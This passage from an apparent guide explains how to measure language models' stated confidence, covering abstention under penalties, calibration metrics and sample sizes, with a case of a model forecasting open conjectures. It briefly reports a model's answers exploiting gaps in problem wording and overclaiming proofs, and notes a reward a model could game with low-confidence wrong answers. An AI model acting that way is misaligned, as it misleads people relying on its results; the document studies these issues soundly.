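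The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward that Damani and colleagues devised. Average confidence moved closer to average accuracy, but the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues explain this with a proof that the strength with which training can raise or lower a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states that value. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand replies, training has little chance to reward it. They added an earlier training stage that shows the model equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, which improved both its calibration and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

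Cacioli's experiment shows how much the choice of examples matters. Gemma learned nothing useful from examples limited to questions it usually got right, because nearly all of them showed high confidence. When the other questions were included, it learned to state a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of its answers at 95%, 77% were right, compared with 22% at 5%. This helps flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but it provides only two levels of confidence, and the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

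Because confidence figures cluster, small differences such as 92% against 95% carry little information. Testers should therefore always publish how often each value occurred.

### Whether stated confidence reports an internal signal

A model could state poor confidence figures because it contains no information about its own reliability, or because that information doesn't reach the text. To find out which, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied open models from three families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and writing its output, and looked for weighted sums of them that predict something of interest. Each sum corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

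In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the model's activations predicted how often it would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Another predicted the confidence it would state. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This suggests that stated confidence is not a direct report of the accuracy signal. Pushing the activations along the confidence direction raised or lowered stated confidence, which ranged from 18% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems.

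These models' stated confidence therefore seems to come largely from something other than their best internal evidence of accuracy. The stated figures may still be informative, because values along perpendicular directions can be correlated if the activations vary along both directions together. Finding the accuracy signal also required training on known results, and its presence does not prove that the model uses it.

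*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions when it had to answer, then gave the model the option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other features tested. So a signal of reliability can be closely tied to what a model does, even if the confidence figure it states is poor.

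Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking a model for its confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, its internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, at up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the two directions were opposed, at down to −0.63. This is a reason to try asking for confidence in a separate run, but the evidence concerns internal directions in small models, so it doesn't show that every model would give better figures that way. A separate run that doesn't show the model its answer also measures confidence about the question rather than confidence in that answer. A pilot that compares both methods on the same items would show which gives better figures for a given model.

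### Announcing a penalty for wrong answers

Marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps to explain why false answers persist after training, because developers choose between models by such scores. Of the ten popular test sets it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. On this view, adding a few tests for false answers would not help much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

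The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and a matching penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Cancelling −*pt* from both sides leaves *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

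With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here by mistake.) Answering then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and loses an average of 0.2 points at 70%. A prompt could read, "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. Right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers lose 3, and 'I don't know' scores 0."

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested announced scoring rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The rules gave credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, but the best strategy is the same in both cases. All four models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

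The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt announced a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Other tests show that models often ignore announced penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. On harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with the largest. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models answered almost every question even when the penalties made it better to decline most of them.

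In a direct reply to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The high abstention rate was therefore mostly a response to the wording, though a tester who used only one threshold would have mistaken it for caution.

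Low confidence doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. If its confidence were always below 50%, declining nearly everything at every threshold could be consistent. But without the extra line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, and with fixed confidence values, a higher threshold should never reduce abstention. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but their decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

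These findings mean that abstention is a poor measure of confidence until the tester has checked that the model follows the rule. The tester can check this by running the same items at several thresholds. The abstention rate should not fall as the threshold rises, and a model that declines a question at 50% should not answer it at 90%. The findings do not refute the argument about incentives, because nobody had trained these models under announced penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train one model to adjust to any threshold.

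For a model that fails the check, the tester can collect an answer and a confidence figure for every item and apply the threshold afterwards. In Moon's tests at a 50% threshold, applying the threshold to recalibrated P(True) kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. Letting the models decide for themselves, with the "I abstain" line, kept 7% of the answers, of which 82% were right, and scored lower. But when Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a 75% threshold, it scored worse than declining every question. A tester with five categories should therefore check the fit in each.

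### Scoring refusals

A refusal is a readable reply, unlike an unfinished answer, and needs its own column in the results. Kalai and colleagues' figures for two OpenAI models on the same 4,326 questions show why. Rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, among questions answered* | 43% | 21% |
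| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point* | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told always to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Counting refusals as wrong makes o4-mini look better, although it gave almost four times as many false answers. Dropping refusals makes GPT-5-mini look twice as accurate as o4-mini. When both had to guess, their accuracy was nearly equal. GPT-5-mini had declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong, so the 43% measures its accuracy on an easier set of questions. A model could raise that figure close to 100% by answering only the few questions that are easiest for it.

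No single figure avoids both distortions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses three measures, which are coverage (the share of questions answered), selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), and a score that penalises errors. For GPT-5-mini, coverage is 37% and selective risk is 57%. The tester should set the penalty before seeing the results, because a larger penalty favours the model that declines more questions.

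The tester also has to decide what counts as declining. "I'm not certain, but it may have been Max Born" gives a name, so it should count as a low-confidence answer. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, the model declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and only later or less directly in another 7.7%. A program that searches the opening for "I don't know" would miss the second group, so the tester should check a sample by hand.

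Refusals also leave gaps in the confidence record, because there is no answer to mark right or wrong. The tester can fill these gaps by running the suite again and telling the model always to give its best guess and a confidence figure. The second run provides calibration data for every item and shows how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

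## Scoring confidence against correctness

For each item, the tester records the model's confidence *p*, from 0 to 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The common measures all compare confidence with outcomes, but they do so differently enough that the same answers can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

An invented run of 100 questions is enough to show how each measure works. The model in it states only two confidence values.

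| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | −10 points |
| All (mean 75%) | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0 |

### The overconfidence gap and the reliability table

The simplest measure needs no choices from the tester:

overconfidence gap = mean of *p* − mean of *y*

The mean of *y* is the accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. In the example, the gap is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 even though the model's confidence is ten points off on every question, because overconfidence on one half of the questions cancels underconfidence on the other.

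The table above is a reliability table, which avoids the problem by listing each group separately. A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, overconfident groups below it and underconfident groups above it.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a table comparing predicted chances of rain with how often it rained, based on 85 forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, but only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more. Brier added that a good match between predicted and observed rates isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because a reader also needs to know how often the forecasts were near 0 or 100%. A reliability diagram should therefore show the number of answers behind each point.

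### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the reliability table into one number. The tester sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence, and computes

ECE = Σ *w* × |*c* − *a*|

where *c* is a bin's mean confidence, *a* its accuracy, *w* its share of all the answers, and Σ means adding up over the bins. The vertical bars drop the minus sign, so opposite errors no longer cancel. The example gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, an average miss of ten points. Dropping the sign has a price, which Steyvers and colleagues note: the same ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

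A more serious weakness of ECE is that a model can score perfectly without distinguishing between its answers. If the model in the invented run had stated 75% for all 100 answers, its ECE would have fallen from 0.10 to zero. But the user would have lost the only useful information in the record, that answers at 90% were right somewhat more often than answers at 60%.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Testers commonly use ten or fifteen of equal width. With only two, one for confidence below 50% and one for the rest, all the answers in the example fall into the same bin and the ECE is zero again. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that grouping can hide a model's underlying calibration error but never add to it. Narrower bins hide less of the error, but each holds fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy.

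Another option is to give every bin the same number of answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared this with equal-width bins on identical answers and found that the ECE changed by up to 0.037 (for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick). That is more than the 0.027 difference in ECE between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The choice of bins matters so much because stated confidence clusters at a few values. On a coarser confidence scale, from 0 to 20, the two kinds of bin usually agreed to within 0.01. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that changing only the number of bins can reverse which of two predictors looks better calibrated.

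Smooth ECE averages the error *p* − *y* for each answer with the errors of answers at nearby confidence, instead of grouping answers into bins. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, closer neighbours get more weight. The method sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting error, so the tester does not choose it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues computed both versions. With ten bins, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had similar ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086. Smoothing widened the gap, giving 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

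Smoothing suits token probabilities, which can take any value. For stated confidence, it is easier to make each value its own group, as in the example, and merge rare values with their neighbours. In either case, the tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Zero is perfect, and 1 means that the model was always certain and always wrong. The model in the example scores 0.195. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.)

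Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. Statisticians call such a score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one.

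The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Let *q* be the real chance that an answer is right and *p* the confidence that the model states. With probability *q* the cost is (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it is *p*². The expected cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't contain *p*, so the model cannot change it. The term before it is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so stating the real chance is the only way to reach the minimum.

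Squaring is essential here. Without it, the penalty is the plain distance between *p* and *y*, which rewards overconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% then incurs an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% incurs only 0.30. A developer who selected models by this rule would end up with models that report 100% confidence in any answer more likely than not to be right. Gneiting and Raftery warn against a close relative of this rule, the linear score, which also rewards exaggeration despite looking sensible.

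ECE isn't proper either. On a limited number of items, even a model that reports its true confidence will have some calibration error by chance, and reporting a different confidence can sometimes lower its expected ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a version of ECE that removes this incentive, using squared errors and bins with equal numbers of answers. Testers who report the Brier score already have a measure without this incentive.

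### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.195 doesn't say what is wrong with the model. Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the score, and the algebra above does most of the work. Apply it to each group of answers, with the group's stated confidence *c* in place of *p* and its accuracy *a* in place of *q*. The group's Brier score is then (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Averaging over the groups, and writing *A* for the overall accuracy, gives

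Brier score = Σ *w*(*c* − *a*)² − Σ *w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*).

The first term measures calibration, and zero is best. Meteorologists call it reliability, although a high value means unreliable forecasts. The second term, resolution, grows as the accuracy of the groups moves away from the average. It is subtracted, so a higher value is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the model's overall accuracy and is largest when the model is right half the time. In the example, the terms combine to give 0.0100 − 0.0025 + 0.1875 = 0.1950.

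Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more concrete reading. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy of its group, so that 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 70%, lowers the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.185. This reduction of 0.010 is the calibration term. A model that stated 75% throughout would score 0.1875, which is better than the model's actual 0.195 but worse than 0.185 by 0.0025, the resolution. By the standard in Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), these confidence figures are not useful, because their resolution is smaller than their calibration error.

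The comparison with a constant forecast gives a handy rescaled figure, the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*A*(1 − *A*)]

The Brier skill score is 1 if the model gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one, 0 if its confidence is always equal to its accuracy, and negative if it does worse than that constant. The example scores −0.04. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are not strictly proper, but for the Brier version the advantage from hedging vanishes as the number of items grows.

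In real data, the split can reverse a conclusion based on ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares ways of measuring confidence in small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. For stated confidence, the researchers converted five verbal labels, such as "fairly confident", to probabilities and recalibrated them.

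| | ECE, ten bins | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of sampling agreement, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Stated confidence did well on ECE largely by staying near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50% after recalibration.

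### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. In the form where lower is better, a right answer scores −ln *p* and a wrong one scores −ln(1 − *p*). It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats errors made with near certainty.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
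| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score treats 99% and 99.9% confidence as almost the same. The logarithmic score separates them more, which matters to someone who relies on answers without checking them, because one error in a hundred is very different from one in a thousand. But a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average logarithmic score infinite, and chat models readily state 100%. Testers therefore cap confidence at a value such as 99%, and the choice of cap can determine the result.

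The Brier and logarithmic scores also behave differently in the training reward of Damani and colleagues, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for the stated confidence. If the model states its real chance *q* of being right and the penalty is the Brier score, the average reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so a likelier answer always gets a higher reward. With the logarithmic penalty, a likelier answer can get a lower reward. When the model states its real chance, the average is −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and −0.05 for one with a 1% chance. A model could thus get a higher reward by giving an answer it is nearly sure is wrong and stating very low confidence in it.

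### AUROC

AUROC ignores the size of the confidence figures and looks only at their order. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

In the example, 75 right and 25 wrong answers make 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 15 = 600 of them, and 925 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (600 + 462.5)/1,875 = 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A model that always states the same confidence produces only ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 even if its ECE is good.

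AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on how the confidences are ranked and not on their values. If the model had given confidences of 2% instead of 90% and 1% instead of 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.57. AUROC also requires enough wrong answers to compare with the right ones, and strong models may not produce enough on easy items.

### A worked case: 100 open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) applied most of these measures to research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* On 12 August 2026, they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with the tools of calculus. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately known. They also told the model to choose only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample,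 and then to give a probability for each. The model worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers have a Lean proof for each success.

The formulas are the same, but the confidence here is a forecast made before any attempt, so *y* is 1 if the model later solves the problem.

The scoring excludes thirteen of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it was making the list. Two were missing a condition in their wording, and the model's answers exploited the gap without settling the intended conjecture. Three didn't state a clear true-or-false question. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. The other 78 count as failures, including three that someone else solved in the meantime.

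| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.03 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.79 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.32 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.103 | | 44.64 |

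Dividing 44.64 by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The overall gap is 0.617 − 0.103 = 0.514, which differs only because of rounding. The two match because the model was overconfident in all five bands, so no gaps cancel when the bands are combined. Merging some or all of the bands would therefore not change the ECE, so the choice of bins doesn't explain the result. The forecasts added up to about 54 solved problems, six times the actual number.

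The Brier score was 0.351. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who said 10.3%, the observed rate, every time would have scored 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. Splitting the score by the five bands gives a calibration term of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.350, slightly below the actual score because the split treats forecasts within a band as equal when they differ slightly. About three quarters of the score is miscalibration.

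The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714, which means that about 501 of the 702 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem were in the right order. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones, but not to treat the ratings as probabilities of success.

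That advantage is modest and may be partly luck. Replacing every forecast with the success rate of its band would give a Brier score of 0.083, only a little better than the 0.093 from a constant forecast. Five of the nine successes came from two arguments, each of which settled several related problems. When the researchers accounted for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the plausible range for AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The paper also doesn't report how much effort went into each problem. If the model put more effort into problems it rated as more likely to be solved, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

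The exclusions matter less. With all 100 problems and 13 successes, the ECE is 0.494 and the AUROC is 0.709. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a promising reduction of a problem for a full proof. It did so in its one remaining forecast of 90%, where the attempt ended in inequalities it couldn't prove.

The model's choice of problems affects how to interpret the 0.513 gap. There are no forecasts below 50%, so with nine successes in 87 the gap could not have been smaller than about 0.40. Selection can't make a calibrated model overconfident, however. If a model is right about 60% of the time when its forecast is 60%, and likewise at every other level, discarding the low forecasts doesn't change the accuracy of the rest. A calibrated model should therefore have solved at least half of these problems.

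If a model's forecasts are noisy, however, the problems that clear the 50% bar will include many that it overrated and leave out those it underrated. The 51-point gap therefore applies to problems that this model picks as promising. The gap would probably be smaller on a list drawn up by mathematicians, where many honest forecasts would be close to zero. Such a list might also make the ranking look better, because it is easier to tell hopeless problems from promising ones than to rank the promising ones.

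### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores only over exactly the same set of situations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why this matters for the Brier score: a constant forecast at the right rate scores 0.25 on coin tosses but close to zero on near certainties. In a test suite, this problem remains even when two models answer the same questions, because *y* records whether each model's own answer was right and so can differ between them.

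The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues on 200 multiple-choice questions contain a clear example.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |

Opus has the better Brier score but the worse calibration. Its higher accuracy lowers the uncertainty term from 0.207 to 0.190, which accounts for half of its lead. The other half must come mostly from resolution, since its calibration is worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported a similar pattern in neural networks, which had become worse calibrated while making fewer errors.

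Accuracy and calibration scores often improve together, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misleads testers. Suppose two models report 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. The more accurate model has a better ECE (0.10 against 0.30) and a better Brier score (0.17 against 0.33), even though both express confidence in the same way. Across 40 comparisons of real models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger lead in ECE (the correlation was negative, at −0.67, because lower ECE is better).

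Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on the questions that both got right or both got wrong. These were typically 78% of the questions. Another of their methods keeps all the answers but gives the more accurate model's errors extra weight until the two models' accuracies match. After such adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

These adjustments measure something different from the raw scores. Suppose one model assigns 80% confidence to its answers and is right 80% of the time, while another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's results to 60% accuracy makes it appear 20 points overconfident, although its confidence figures would not have misled anyone who trusted them. Raw calibration is the relevant measure for users, because calibration is a relation between confidence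 and accuracy and has no meaning when either is held fixed. The adjusted comparison is useful for finding which model lowers its confidence more on questions that both get wrong.

### Which measures to report

The reliability table should come first, with the number of answers at each confidence level. If each stated value has its own row, readers can compute every other measure from it, though smooth ECE requires suitable software. Accuracy, the overconfidence gap, the Brier score with its three parts, and AUROC should appear next to the table. The gap shows the direction of the error, which ECE and the Brier score do not. The Brier score is the measure to use for ranking models, or whenever developers have a reason to exploit the score.

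ECE is worth adding so that readers can compare the results with other studies, as long as the tester states the bins. *CALIBER* (2026) reports it with the Brier score and AUROC, because confidence can match accuracy on average and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is worth adding where a wrong answer given with near-certainty would be harmful, if the tester states the cap.

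Confidence scores that are poorly calibrated but rank right answers above wrong ones are usually more useful than well-calibrated scores that don't. Recalibration can correct scores that are uniformly too high, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if both have the same score.

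## How many items to run and when a difference is real

Every score depends partly on which items the test happened to include. A model that gets 40 of 50 letter counts right might get 36 or 43 right on another 50 from the same generator. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. If a tester repeated the test many times with new items and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

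### Items needed to measure accuracy

The Wilson interval suits items that are either right or wrong. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the ends of the 95% interval are

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*).

| Right | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67.0% to 88.8% | 21.8 points |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% | 11.0 points |
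| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 5.0 points |

Halving the width takes about four times as many items. To plan a test, the tester can choose a margin *h* on either side of the score and compute

*n* ≈ 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*².

At an expected accuracy of 80%, a tester needs about 246 items for a margin of error of 5 points and about 683 for a margin of 3 points. A tester who doesn't know what accuracy to expect can safely assume 50%, because it requires the most items (384 for a margin of 5 points). Each category needs this many items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and runs against their budget.

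Many studies use a simpler interval than Wilson's, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The two are almost the same with 1,000 items, but the simpler one is unreliable on small sets. If a model gets 50 of 50 right, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked both on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's did well even on much smaller sets.

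### Why calibration needs more items

Accuracy pools all the items, so lucky and unlucky results largely cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) splits the items into bins and uses the absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each one, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence for each of the five answers in a bin, the bin's accuracy will often differ from 80% by chance, and ECE counts that difference as error.

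| Right out of 5 | Probability | Gap from 0.8 | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.2 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.2 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.007 | 0.6 or more | 0.004 |
| Average gap | | | 0.131 |

A perfectly calibrated model would still show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.13 on a category of 50 items split into ten bins of five. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin falls to 0.07 with 20 items per bin, 0.045 with 50 and 0.032 with 100.

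*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same upward bias in simulations based on image classifiers. It estimated that a tester with fewer than 500 items can reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 points, and that detecting an error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 items. Those figures assume confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Testing a model that states only a few confidence values takes fewer items, because there are more answers at each value.

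Small samples inflate ECE less when calibration is poor, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 sentences that test for gender bias. The mean ECE fell modestly, from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, but the standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 understates the variation a tester would see with newly written items, because two subsets of 500 out of 771 share about two thirds of their sentences.

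The easiest remedy is to use fewer bins, or bins with equal numbers of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found bins with equal numbers less biased than bins of equal width. *Rescaling confidence* notes that stated confidence clusters at a few values, which leaves most equal-width bins empty or nearly empty.

Another option is to correct the measured calibration error by subtracting the amount expected by chance. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of items needed then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than the number of bins itself. Going from 5 bins to 20 therefore takes twice as many items instead of four times as many.

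A third remedy compares the model with a simulated calibrated one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes the method under the name consistency resampling. In its simplest form, the tester:

1. keeps the model's confidence figures and discards the real outcomes;
2. marks each answer right or wrong at random, with a chance of being right equal to its confidence;
3. computes the ECE, and repeats this several thousand times;
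4. counts how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

The made-up run of 100 questions in the previous section had an ECE of 0.10. A calibrated model with the same confidence figures would have an average ECE of 0.044 across repeated runs, and would reach 0.10 in about 4% of them. Chance is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation.

Chance does not explain the gap between the model's forecasts and the results on the 87 conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the problems independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. Some of the problems were related, so the true probability is higher, but the Wilson interval for 9 out of 87 runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the mean forecast of 61.7%.

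Bootstrap intervals show how much an ECE might vary. The tester draws a new set of the same size from the tested items, allowing repeats, and computes its ECE. After 2,000 draws, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this with 1,000 questions for models trained differently. The intervals overlapped heavily, and differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 40% of the time. However, a bootstrap cannot show that a model is calibrated, because each new draw adds chance error to the error already in the data, which tends to make the interval too high.

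The overconfidence gap avoids most of these problems because it keeps its sign and needs no bins. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured value and the true one, is the standard deviation of *p* − *y* divided by √*n*. In the invented run, the standard error is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 points on either side of zero. For a category with 200 items, the gap and the Brier score are safer than ECE as the main figures to report.

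### Items that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent, meaning that once the model's overall accuracy is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Items from the same template are often not independent, because a model that misreads their shared wording may fail all of them.

Suppose four templates produce ten items each, and a model gets 10, 10, 9 and 3 right. Its accuracy is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Treating the items as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 6.3 points. To account for clustering by template, the tester subtracts the expected 8 from each template's total, which gives 2, 2, 1 and −5. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by the number of items, which is √34/40, or 14.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many other templates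 would behave like the fourth.

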